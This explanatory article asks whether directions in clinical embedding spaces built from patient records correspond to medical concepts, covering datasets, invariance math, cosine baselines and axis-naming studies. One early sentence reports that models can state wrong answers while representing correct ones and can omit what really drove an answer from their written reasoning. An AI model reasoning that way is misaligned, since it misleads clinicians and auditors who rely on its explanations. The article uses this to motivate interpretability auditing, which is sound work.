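# Whether Directions in Clinical Embedding Spaces Correspond to Medical Concepts

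## Patient records as vectors, and what a claim about a direction says

A clinical embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a machine-learning model uses to represent something from patient records, such as a diagnosis code, a hospital stay, a doctor's note or a whole patient. The model learns these numbers from data, and nobody assigns them meanings beforehand. Researchers often report that a direction in the space of embeddings corresponds to a medical concept such as heart failure, so that patients whose embeddings lie further along it are more likely to have the condition. Such a report can mean several things, and good evidence for one of them may not be evidence for another.

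Whether directions correspond to concepts matters in practice because developers want to use these models on real patients. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* argues that models trained on electronic health records (EHRs) are candidates for high-stakes clinical use, and that accurate predictions do not reveal what medical knowledge underlies them. Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, argue the same for language models. They cite earlier findings that a model can represent the correct answer internally while writing a wrong one, and that its written reasoning can omit what drove the answer. An audit of the text alone would miss both. An auditor could use directions that correspond to concepts to check whether a model had represented a patient's kidney disease before it recommended a drug, but the check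 would give false assurance if the correspondence were only apparent.

### What a record contains

An electronic health record (EHR) is a patient's stored medical history. *Electronic Health Records*, a US government guide, lists progress notes, vital signs, diagnoses, medications, allergies, radiology images and test results among an EHR's contents, along with administrative and billing data. Some of this is free text and some is measurements, but much of it is standard codes, with separate code systems for laboratory tests, drugs and procedures.

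The standard system for coding diagnoses is the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which the World Health Organization (WHO) maintains. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) lists more than 17,000 diagnostic categories in the current revision, and its listed uses include reimbursement, public health surveillance and the coding of deaths. Most of the research described here uses older American versions. The United States switched from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM on 1 October 2015, according to CDC's *International Classification of Diseases, Clinical Modification (ICD–CM)*. Type 2 diabetes without complications, for example, is 250.00 in ICD-9-CM and E11.9 in ICD-10-CM, so a database that spans the switch has two codes for the same illness. The codes are arranged in a hierarchy, and the broad chapters at the top are mostly based on body systems.

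Researchers usually treat an ICD code as the true answer to whether a patient has a disease, so it matters how hospitals assign the codes. *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure at one Boston hospital. Trained staff read the signed notes and assign up to 39 diagnoses per stay, which the hospital stores as billing data. The order of the list reflects medical importance only roughly, since the billing department has little reason to get it exactly right. Vaidyanathan and colleagues add that coders often carry entries over from earlier stays or include them for billing purposes. They therefore kept only the primary code of each stay and sorted those codes into 17 chapters, which removes some of the noise but makes the concepts very coarse. A direction that tracks an ICD code therefore tracks what coders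 entered for billing, and tracks the disease only indirectly.

Four public datasets recur in this research. MIMIC-III (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2016, *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*) covers 38,597 adults in intensive care at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from 2001 to 2012. MIMIC-IV covers emergency and intensive-care patients at the same hospital from 2008 to 2019. *M3*, a paper on querying such data through chatbots, reports that a recent version of MIMIC-IV has about 364,627 people and 546,028 hospitalizations. eICU-CRD (Pollard, Johnson and colleagues, 2018, *The eICU Collaborative Research Database*) covers 200,859 stays in intensive-care and similar units at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. *INSPECT* (Huang, Huo and colleagues, 2023) contains long-term coded records and 23,248 chest CT scans from 19,402 Stanford patients at risk of pulmonary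 embolism, a blood clot in the lung.

The two MIMIC databases share a Boston hospital and several years of admissions, so finding the same result in both is weak evidence that it generalizes. eICU-CRD is a stronger test because that hospital is not part of the programme that produced it. However, its creators removed the free-text notes, so it cannot be used to study how language models process them.

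### Four kinds of embedding space

The oldest claims concern embeddings of single medical codes. A naive scheme gives each of N codes its own coordinate, a one in that place and zeros everywhere else. Every code is then equally far from every other, and bronchitis is no closer to pneumonia than to a broken wrist. Choi, Schuetz and colleagues (2016), in *Medical Concept Representation Learning from Electronic Health Records*, replaced this with skip-gram, a method from language research. They arranged each patient's diagnosis, drug and procedure codes in order of time. The algorithm takes one code as the target and tries to predict its neighbours, typically five on either side, then slides along to the next target. If v(c) is the vector of code c, the predicted probability that code c′ appears near it is

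$$p(c' \mid c) = \frac{\exp\big(v(c') \cdot v(c)\big)}{\sum_{k} \exp\big(v(k) \cdot v(c)\big)}$$

where the dot multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products, and the sum runs over all codes. Training starts from arbitrary vectors and adjusts them to make the neighbours that really occurred more probable. From 265,336 primary-care patients in California the procedure produced 100 numbers for each of 38,599 codes.

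Codes that appear alongside the same other codes end up close together. Metformin, glucose test strips and the diabetic foot exam lay near diabetes, but so did lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. Closeness reflects which codes turn up together, a looser relation than sameness of meaning. It also depends on what counts as "near" in a record. In *Learning Low-Dimensional Representations of Medical Concepts*, Choi, Chiu and Sontag used the insurance claims of about four million people, where many codes share a date and their exact order means little. They cut each timeline into intervals, deleted duplicates within each interval and shuffled the rest before running skip-gram. Without those changes they got no sensible embeddings. The largest effort of this kind, *Clinical Concept Embeddings Learned from Massive Sources of Multimodal Medical Data* (Beam, Kompa and colleagues, 2020), combined claims,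 clinical notes and journal articles into vectors for 108,477 medical concepts.

To represent a patient or a hospital stay, a model must combine many codes into a single vector. The simplest method, which Edward Choi and colleagues used to predict heart failure, is to add the vectors of all the codes in the history. A patient's position along any direction is then the sum of the codes' positions, because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products. This no longer holds in models that compute the patient vector with a neural network.

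Newer models process the record as a sequence of events, much as a language model processes words. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) examined FlatASCEND, a small model of this kind with 14.5 million parameters. Each event is one unit, such as DX:SEPSIS for a diagnosis, MED:METFORMIN for a drug, or LAB:HBA1C:Q4 for a long-term blood-sugar reading in the fourth of five bands. The model predicts the next event and the time until it happens. It has a series of layers, and at each layer every event has a hidden state, here a vector of 384 numbers. This state depends on everything earlier in the sequence, so the same drug code has different vectors in different patients. Averaging these vectors over a patient's events gives one vector for that patient.

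Language models that process clinical notes have hidden states too, one for each word or word fragment at each layer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran eleven openly available models on discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV and averaged the states over each note. These models learned mostly from general text, and ICD codes enter only afterwards, as labels for the notes. In a table of code embeddings, each code has its own vector. A "heart failure direction" in a space of note vectors is therefore a rather different object from one in a space of code vectors.

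### A worked example in three dimensions

Suppose a model gives every patient three numbers, and that two of four patients have heart failure.

| Patient | Heart failure | Embedding | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (4, 1, 2) | 4 |
| B | yes | (2, 5, 4) | 6 |
| C | no | (3, −2, 1) | 1 |
| D | no | (−1, 4, 3) | 3 |

Each of the three coordinates corresponds to an axis. A direction is any vector of length one, and it usually mixes several axes. One natural way to find a direction for heart failure is to subtract averages. Patients A and B average (3, 3, 3), C and D average (1, 1, 2), and the difference, called an offset, is (2, 2, 1). Its length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3, so dividing by 3 gives u = (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), called the difference-of-means direction. A patient's projection onto u is the dot product of the patient's vector with u. For patient A that is (4·2 + 1·2 + 2·1)/3 = 4, and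 the table lists the other patients' projections.

The AUC measures how well such scores separate the two groups. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores above a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Along u, both heart-failure patients score above both others, so the AUC is 1. Along the first axis alone, the heart-failure patients score 4 and 2 and the others score 3 and −1. Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. The second and third axes each give 0.75 as well. No single coordinate separates the groups perfectly, but a mixture of all three does. This seems to be typical of real embeddings. *Glyph* (2026) describes their individual dimensions as mixtures of unrelated clinical concepts, and in some models the choice of axes is arbitrary.

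Cosine similarity compares the orientation of two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

The cosine is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at a right angle. Between u and the first axis it is 2/3, an angle of about 48 degrees. Doubling patient A's vector to (8, 2, 4) doubles the projection onto u to 8 but leaves the cosine with u at 0.87. This matters when a patient's vector is a sum over codes, because a longer record tends to produce a longer vector, which can increase the projection. There is no fixed value above which a cosine counts as high. Beam and colleagues compared each pair of supposedly related concepts with 10,000 random pairs from the same categories, and counted the relation as found only if the pair's cosine was higher than those of 95 percent of the random pairs.

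The perfect AUC in the example proves nothing, because the same four patients were used to compute the direction and to measure the AUC. With hundreds of dimensions and few patients, perfect separation is easy to get even when the labels are meaningless. A serious study computes the direction on one set of patients and measures the AUC on another.

### Four claims about one direction

The weakest claim about a direction is one of readout, that the projection onto it separates new patients with the concept from those without. The usual evidence is an AUC, either for a direction like u or for a probe, a simple classifier trained on the embeddings. This evidence shows that the embeddings contain information about the concept, but not whether that information concerns the disease itself or something that accompanies it.

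Specificity is the further claim that the direction responds to this concept and not to others. Suppose the example also includes a patient E, who has kidney failure and swollen legs but a sound heart, and whose embedding is (5, 0, 5). E's projection is 5, higher than that of patient A, who does have heart failure. The AUC over all five patients is still 0.83, which many papers would report as a good result, yet the direction may well stand for fluid retention. Only well-chosen comparison cases can reveal this. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested specificity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an embedding as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned dictionary. They took the ten best-separating features for each ICD chapter. In their Qwen models, on average fewer than one of the ten became active on notes from the neighbouring chapter, and almost none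 did on sentences about geography, sport and food. This is decent evidence of specificity at the level of whole organ systems, but it doesn't show that the features distinguish heart failure from other heart diseases, which are in the same chapter.

A direction may also be unstable. Suppose a second hospital runs the same model on its own patients and gets the offset (1, −2, 2). Its cosine with (2, 2, 1) is 0, because 2 − 4 + 2 = 0. Both hospitals could report an excellent AUC for "the heart failure direction" even though their directions are orthogonal. A direction has to be stable across patients, hospitals and repeated training, and stability in one respect does not guarantee stability in the others. Sainsbury and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the same FlatASCEND layer from three random starting points and found that only 21 percent of the features recurred, using a cosine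 above 0.7 as the criterion. They advise treating individual features as illustrations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues applied the directions from their Qwen models, without refitting, to questions written by patients, and the directions kept 45 to 86 percent of their separation above chance. At those rates, an AUC of 0.90 would fall to between 0.68 and 0.84, so saying that a direction transfers can describe quite different outcomes.

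The strongest claim is that the model uses the direction to produce its output. Readout does not imply this. Suppose the model in the example computes a risk score by subtracting the second coordinate from the first. Patient C, at (3, −2, 1), gets 5. Moving C three units along u, the full distance between the average patient without heart failure and the average patient with it, gives (5, 0, 2), and the score is still 5. Heart failure is perfectly readable in this model but has no effect on what it predicts. A specific and stable direction would still be enough for an auditor who only wants an alarm for overlooked diagnoses, but not for one who wants to know why the model gave a patient a certain score.

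To test whether a model uses a direction, researchers have to change the model's internal state and watch the output. They also need a comparison, since almost any large enough change to the state will alter the output. Sainsbury and colleagues removed features linked to high readings of INR, a measure of slow blood clotting, to see whether FlatASCEND would still generate the rise in INR that follows the drug warfarin. In three of four experiments, the effect was larger than the average effect of removing random features, but in all four it fell within the range that random removals produced. The experiments therefore do not establish that the model uses those features, however sensible their labels look. A table of code embeddings has no output, so a claim of use makes sense only once someone has built a predictor on top of it.

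## What mathematics says about axes and directions

In the worked example, heart failure had a perfect direction but no perfect axis. The same is likely true of many clinical embeddings, because nothing in their training objective favors placing a concept along a single coordinate. A few lines of algebra prove this for the simplest models. Other models have elements that do fix the axes, and researchers disagree about how much meaning those axes carry.

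### Rotating a table of code embeddings

The skip-gram formula contains the embeddings only inside dot products, v(c′) · v(c). Let R be a rotation, that is, a matrix with RᵀR = I, and replace every vector v(c) by Rv(c). Then

$$(Rv(c')) \cdot (Rv(c)) = v(c')^{\top} R^{\top} R\, v(c) = v(c') \cdot v(c)$$

Rotating all the embedding vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged, so the predicted probabilities and the training loss also stay the same. No amount of patient data can therefore give a reason to prefer one version over the other, even though each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones.

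The four patients from the worked example show how much this can matter. One rotation has rows (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3), the first of which is the heart failure direction u.

| Patient | Heart failure | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (4, 1, 2) | (4, −1, 2) |
| B | yes | (2, 5, 4) | (6, 3, 0) |
| C | no | (3, −2, 1) | (1, −2, 3) |
| D | no | (−1, 4, 3) | (3, 4, −1) |

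The rotation leaves all lengths and angles unchanged. But each of the old axes separated the groups with an AUC of 0.75, while the new first axis has an AUC of 1 and the other two have 0.5. An expert would report one clear heart failure axis in the new table and three vague ones in the old table, although the tables differ only in their coordinate system. The same is true of patient vectors that are sums of code vectors, since rotating the codes rotates the sum. A claim about a direction remains true after the rotation, because the direction rotates along with the patients.

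Choi and colleagues used a simplified skip-gram in which a code has the same vector whether it is the target or the neighbour. The original method gives each code two vectors, v(c) as a target and w(c) as a neighbour, and predicts from w(c′) · v(c). This leaves far more freedom. Apply any invertible matrix M to the target vectors and its inverse transpose to the others:

$$(M^{-\top} w) \cdot (Mv) = w^{\top} M^{-1} M v = w \cdot v$$

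M may stretch the space as well as rotate it, and stretching changes angles. The target vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If M multiplies the first coordinate by ten, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), with a cosine of 99/101, or 0.98. Dividing the first coordinate of every neighbour vector by ten compensates exactly, so the model makes the same predictions even though two codes that looked unrelated by cosine now look like near-synonyms.

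Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, worked this out for recommender systems, which also score a user and an item by a dot product. The result depends on how training penalizes large numbers. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two sets of vectors, the axes can be rescaled freely. In a model with as many dimensions as items, one such rescaling makes the cosine between any two different items zero. If the penalty applies to each set separately, as ordinary weight decay does, the solution is unique up to rotation, so cosines are well defined. The paper leaves open whether those cosines are the best measure of similarity.

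Ordinary gradient descent also limits which solutions training can reach. With very small steps, it holds the difference VVᵀ − WWᵀ constant, where the columns of V and W are the target and neighbour vectors. If both sets of vectors start near zero, they therefore end with similar shapes. This similarity comes from gradient descent rather than the objective, so a different optimiser may not produce it.

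The same algebra applies wherever a neural network applies a linear layer W to a hidden state h, since applying WD⁻¹ to Dh gives the same output as applying W to h. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, inserted such a matrix D into a small network trained on handwritten digits. Its predictions stayed identical, but the cosines between images shifted by 0.13 on average. The lists of ten nearest neighbours before and after had an average Jaccard index (shared entries divided by all distinct entries) of 0.72. This corresponds to one or two replacements in a list of ten, though Cain reads it as 28 percent of neighbours changing.

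Stretching the space doesn't change whether a linear probe can separate the patients. If weights p separate them before a change M, the weights M⁻ᵀp give each patient the same score as before. But stretching can change how well a difference-of-means direction separates them. In the first version of the example, multiplying the third coordinate by ten changes the offset to (2, 2, 10). Patient D, who does not have heart failure, then projects further along the offset than patient A, who does, and the AUC falls from 1 to 0.75. A probe on the same stretched vectors could still reach 1. So when a difference-of-means direction separates patients worse than a probe, the scaling of the space may be the only reason.

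### What can make an axis special

The rotation argument fails if anything in the model or its training treats coordinates one at a time. The clearest example is a constraint that no coordinate can be negative. If many embeddings have coordinates at or near zero, most rotations would make some of those coordinates negative. Med2Vec, a model that embeds clinical codes and whose axes experts have tried to name, has this constraint.

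A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone, so the vectors (1, −1) and (1, −2) both become (1, 0). If both are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0) and (2.12, −0.71), which the ReLU maps to two different vectors. The information a ReLU layer discards therefore depends on where the axes are. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) proved that the only invertible matrices that can be moved from one side of a ReLU layer to the other without changing the output are those that reorder the axes and rescale them by positive factors. Without an activation function, any invertible matrix can be moved this way. They then transformed one layer of a trained image classifier just before its ReLU and retrained the later layers. The network recovered much better from a random reordering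 and rescaling than from a random rotation.

Sparsity penalties also push embeddings towards the axes. The usual penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. It is 1 for the vector (1, 0) but 1.41 for the same vector turned by 45 degrees, (0.71, 0.71), so minimising it tends to produce embeddings with a few large coordinates. Weight decay uses the sum of squares, which is the same for both vectors.

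The choice of optimiser, which is easier to overlook, can also affect whether the axes are arbitrary. Under plain gradient descent, rotating the starting vectors rotates the whole training run, so if the random start favours no direction, every rotated version of the result is equally likely. This argument fails for Adadelta, which Choi and colleagues used, because it adapts the step size for each coordinate separately. Their training procedure may therefore have favoured particular axes, even though their objective does not. Even then, those axes need not have any medical meaning.

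In language models, whether the axes are special depends on which vector one examines. Each layer contains units called neurons, each of which computes one number and passes it through a nonlinear function, so their axes are special in the way that ReLU axes are. Between layers, the model carries a running vector for each word fragment, called the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to this stream. Each neuron therefore has a direction in the stream, which is normally not one of the stream's axes. The hidden states that researchers usually extract from clinical notes are states of this stream. Their axes are poor candidates for medical concepts because, apart from a normalisation step, no function acts on the stream coordinate by coordinate.

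### Concepts as directions, and more concepts than dimensions

If axes are unreliable, directions are the obvious alternative. The linear representation hypothesis holds that the high-level concepts a network uses correspond to directions in its internal space. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, quotes a formulation with two parts. Composition is addition, so a state that involves two concepts is the sum of their vectors. Intensity is scaling, so a stronger or more certain presence of a concept means a longer vector. In symbols,

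$$h \approx a_1 f_1 + a_2 f_2 + \dots + a_k f_k$$

where h is the state, each f is the direction of one concept, and each a is the strength of that concept in the present input. This goes beyond readout, since it also concerns how the network builds and uses the state.

The formula allows k to exceed the number of dimensions. Superposition is the proposal that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by giving them directions that are only nearly orthogonal. This works only while few concepts are present at once. For example, three directions in a plane can be 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If only the first concept is present, the projections onto the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU sets the two negative values to zero. If two are present, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the ReLU still leaves only the correct two, but with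 smaller values. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and every projection is zero.

*FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "superposition" to work from 2020 and summarises a 2022 experiment in which a network in superposition encoded synthetic features in almost orthogonal directions. Superposition also offered an explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) gives such neurons as a main reason researchers came to prefer directions. Superposition can be a problem for clinical models because an intensive-care patient may have a dozen diagnoses at once, and the interference between nearly orthogonal directions grows with the number that are active.

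Some concepts do not fit on one direction. Hewitt cites work that found that language models arrange the days of the week in a ring. A ring needs two dimensions, so projecting the days onto a single direction cannot preserve their cyclic order, though a linear readout can still recover each day. A clinical model could represent the month of admission the same way. Hewitt also cites small recurrent networks that store positions in a nested, onion-like form.

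Hewitt's own experiments tested steering, which means adding a vector to a model's state to change its output. Training produced a single direction that steered a language model towards four different tasks depending on the length of the added vector, which contradicts the idea that scaling a vector only changes a concept's intensity. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered towards their own task but their sum steered towards an unrelated third, which contradicts the idea that adding vectors combines their concepts. One can object that these vectors were found by optimisation, and that a network may treat the directions it learned for itself more simply. Hewitt sees no good reason to call averages of activations more natural, but accepts that some directions may be truly linear, which seems a reasonable conclusion. The experiments give no particular reason to doubt a heart failure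 direction, but they do mean that nobody can assume that doubling the added vector doubles the intensity of the concept.

### The dispute over single neurons

Researchers first disagreed about axes in image models. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that most strongly activated a single unit, then did the same for random directions. In both cases the images shared a recognisable feature, such as a rounded upper stroke in handwritten digits. They concluded that the information lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units, but they judged the likeness only by eye.

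In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) counted the concepts that individual units detected, rather than judging the units by eye. They used images in which people had labelled every region with objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, 1,197 concepts in all. A unit counted as a detector if the regions where it was most active overlapped the regions labelled with one concept by more than 4 percent, measured as shared area over combined area. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in a late layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80 percent, although the rotated layer contained the same information. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports significant drops in two networks.

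These results conflict less than they seem to. The images that project furthest along any direction lie in the same part of the space, so they often resemble one another, and an observer can nearly always name the resemblance. Random directions mostly fail the harder test of matching a concept chosen beforehand. Finding that the top ten diagnoses on an axis "make sense" is therefore weak evidence that the axis matches a medical concept, because the top ten on a random direction might make sense too.

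Godfrey and colleagues traced the special status of the axes to the ReLU activation function. They repeated the rotation test on a ResNet-50, another image classifier, and found the same decline. When they retrained the network without the ReLU on the layer's output, rotation no longer reduced the number of detectors. In a third network, also without the ReLU, rotation increased the number. But both networks without it had far fewer detectors in any coordinate system, so the activation function seems to do more than determine which axes are special.

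The dispute has returned with language models. In 2023 researchers found most neurons in these models uninterpretable, and many turned to sparse autoencoders. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a mistake. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that about 90 percent of these halves in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, while another 7 percent or so have two related jobs. Cammarata also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic polysemantic neurons, and attributes them to flaws in an old image model's architecture and to weak tools. The remaining cases are mostly neurons that grew from one concept into related ones, as when a neuron for the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".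 Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how one counts weak activations and what counts as a single thing.

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire then tested parts of this in a companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They used a larger Qwen model, which sends each word fragment to a few groups of neurons called experts. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations among the expert neurons, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Short written descriptions of the neurons were also 95 percent accurate in distinguishing passages where a neuron fired from random text. At Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the output. One neuron was active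 for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These seem unrelated, but the neuron contributed the word "John" to the output each time. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the sampled cases.

There are also serious objections. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured 23 open models against the same 2.9 percent limit. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as model size increased, but the number needed for each word fragment rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every one of those neurons had a clear label, the computation would still be hard to follow. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch.

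The most useful contribution for clinical embeddings may be Linsefors (2026), *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. Linsefors expects superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons, because the stream needs compression much more and superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If that is right, Cammarata can be right about neurons while the axes of a note embedding remain uninterpretable. A table of skip-gram vectors has no such neurons, so the recent findings do not support naming its axes.

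### How large a cosine arises by chance

Comparing two directions usually means computing their cosine, and the result needs a yardstick. Suppose first that the space is isotropic, meaning that no direction is more likely than another. Fix one unit vector and draw another, r, at random. Rotate the space so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis, which makes the cosine simply r₁, the first coordinate of r. The squares of the d coordinates add up to 1, and by symmetry they have equal averages, so

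$$\mathbb{E}[r_1] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[r_1^2] = \frac{1}{d}$$

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions therefore has a typical size of 1/√d. For d = 448 this is 0.047, and about 95 percent of such cosines lie between −0.09 and 0.09. A cosine of 0.5 would be more than ten standard deviations from zero.

Real embedding spaces are seldom isotropic. Patients typically vary a great deal along a few directions and very little along the rest. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the embeddings, which records how much they vary along each direction, and let x and y be independent random vectors with mean zero and covariance Σ. Then

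$$\mathbb{E}[(x \cdot y)^2] = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2), \qquad \mathbb{E}\lVert x \rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert y \rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$$

where the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Dividing the first quantity by the product of the two average squared lengths gives the approximate average of the squared cosine:

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos^2(x,y)] \approx \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2} = \frac{1}{d_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

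The approximation is good when the vectors do not differ too much in length. If all d directions have equal variance, d_eff equals d. If ten directions share all the variance equally, d_eff is 10 however many coordinates the vectors have, and the typical chance cosine is 1/√10, or 0.32. A cosine of 0.5 is then only about 1.6 standard deviations from zero. In a space of 448 dimensions, one direction with 31 percent of the variance is enough to bring d_eff down to about 10, even if the other 447 share the rest evenly. That direction could reflect something as simple as the length of the record.

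The second formula is usually the relevant one for offsets. If someone shuffles the diagnosis labels and subtracts the average of one random group from that of the other, the result is sampling noise with covariance proportional to Σ. The cosine between offsets from two independent shuffles therefore has a spread of about 1/√d_eff. Using directions drawn evenly from all 448 dimensions as the baseline makes it far too easy for a real offset to look meaningful, so the cosines reported between directions for antibiotic resistance need to be compared with 1/√d_eff instead.

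Whether two offsets are independent matters as much as the dimension. Suppose two offsets use different patients with a diagnosis but subtract the same control group, and all three groups are the same size. With random labels, the shared controls contribute half of the noise in each offset, and the expected cosine is about 0.5 in any number of dimensions. Raw embeddings also share a common component when their average is far from zero, which gives even unrelated patients a positive cosine. Subtracting the overall average removes this component. Whitening the space, which rescales it so that all directions have equal variance, restores d_eff to d. But it also magnifies the directions in which patients hardly vary, and with few patients those are mostly noise.

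## Naming an axis from its highest-scoring items

The oldest way to interpret an axis is to sort all the codes by that coordinate, read the ten highest and choose a name that fits them. The method needs no labels and takes a few minutes, but random directions can produce lists that are just as easy to name, as they did with images.

### Six of Med2Vec's 200 axes

The best-known clinical example is Med2Vec. Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-layer Representation Learning for Medical Concepts*, trained it on four fifths of a dataset from Children's Healthcare of Atlanta, which covers 550,339 patients and 3.36 million visits. The model learns to predict each code from the others in the same visit, as in skip-gram, and to predict the codes of the visits before and after from a vector for the whole visit. Each of the 28,840 codes gets 200 non-negative numbers, many of them zero, so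 the rotation argument does not fully apply. The axes are also easier to interpret than those of ordinary skip-gram, because they have no negative end that needs its own name.

Choi and colleagues printed the ten highest codes for six axes and interpreted each list with medical experts from the hospital.

| Axis | Interpretation | Among the ten highest codes |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | Sickle-cell disease and organ transplants | Sickle-cell disease; transplanted kidney, heart and liver; an anti-rejection drug |
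| 141 | Brain injury and resulting hearing loss | Cystic fibrosis; bleeding in the brain; two kinds of hearing loss |
| 152 | Sports injuries | Ankle fracture; knee X-ray; gymnastics; basketball |
| 184 | Epilepsy | Five codes for joint pain; another joint problem; one epilepsy code |
| 190 | Chromosome anomalies | Down's syndrome; autosomal deletions; acquired hypothyroidism |
| 199 | Congenital paralysis | Cerebral palsy; quadriplegia; a muscle relaxant; wheelchair management |

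The names for axes 152, 190 and 199 look convincing, but the name for axis 184 does not, because six of its ten codes are joint problems. Choi and colleagues suggest that convulsions can cause joint pain, and that a childhood disease called Henoch–Schönlein purpura can cause both joint pain and blood in the stool, which is another code on the list. Each link is medically possible, but someone who saw the list without its name would probably have called it joint pain. The study also relies on this name when it describes one axis of the visit vectors, which draws most strongly on axes 141 and 184, as a group of patients with brain damage, hearing loss and epilepsy.

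Something similar happened in a study of topic models, which sort words into themes. In *Mining heterogeneous clinical notes by multi-modal latent topic model*, one theme extracted from hospital notes was named "hematological" although its most common word was "pillow". The study counted this mismatch against the model, but when people choose a name after seeing the list, they can nearly always find an explanation for the items that don't fit.

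The six axes in the table may not be typical of all 200. If only 3 percent of the axes looked coherent, that would be enough to fill the table. According to the *Med2Vec* code page, the developers chose these six because they correlated strongly with how severely ill patients were. This is better than picking the tidiest lists, but the six are still not a fair sample, so we can't judge the other 194 from them. Axes linked to severity may well be tidier than average, because lifelong conditions such as cerebral palsy bring the same codes to visit after visit.

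Med2Vec also had a formal study in which two medical experts rated the diagnoses, drugs and procedures closest by cosine similarity to each of the 100 most frequent diagnoses. They gave 2 points for a related item, 1 for a possible relation and 0 for none. The average was 1.34, with 1.59 for diagnoses, 1.47 for procedures and 0.95 for drugs. Cosine similarity does not depend on the choice of axes, so the ratings are not evidence about any particular axis. The experts also did not rate random pairs for comparison, so it is hard to know how good 1.34 is.

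### A cohort in which everyone has lupus

In *EHR2Vec*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020) arbitrarily chose three of 512 axes, numbers 180, 274 and 480, and listed the ten highest-scoring items on each. The items came from a set of 10,469 diagnoses, drugs, laboratory tests and symptoms in Chinese hospital notes. They interpreted axis 180 as women with a history of pregnancy who had lupus nephritis, a kidney disease caused by lupus, with abnormal immune tests and steroid treatment. They interpreted axis 274 as lupus nephritis with common lupus drugs, calcium and stomach medicine, and axis 480 as symptoms frequent in lupus, such as rashes and muscle pain.

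All 14,219 patients in the study had lupus. About 90 percent of the patients originally enrolled were women, and the antibody test on both nephritis lists is positive in nearly everyone with the disease. Roughly 40 percent of people with lupus develop nephritis at some point. Most of the details in these interpretations would therefore be true of patients picked at random from the cohort.

Any random direction would, in one sense, give a list that looks like lupus, because every item comes from a lupus patient's notes. Lupus can affect the skin, joints, kidneys, lungs, blood and brain, so a clinician could connect a large share of the 10,469 items to it. Ten items drawn at random will include at least eight lupus-related ones 68 percent of the time if that share is 80 percent, and 93 percent of the time if it is 90 percent.

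Vector length could explain why "lupus nephritis" appears in the top ten on two of the three axes. A blind draw of ten items would include it only about once in a thousand tries, but longer vectors project further, and common items tend to have long vectors in models of this kind because they need large dot products with many other items. If the scores on a random direction follow a bell curve, an item of ordinary length has to score about 3.1 standard deviations above average to reach the top ten. An item with a vector three times as long gets there on 15 percent of random directions, and one with a vector five times as long on 27 percent. No vector can exceed 50 percent, however long, because it points the wrong way on half of them. Lupus nephritis would appear on at least two of three axes 6 percent of the time if its chance per axis were 15 percent, and 18 percent of the time if it were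 27 percent.

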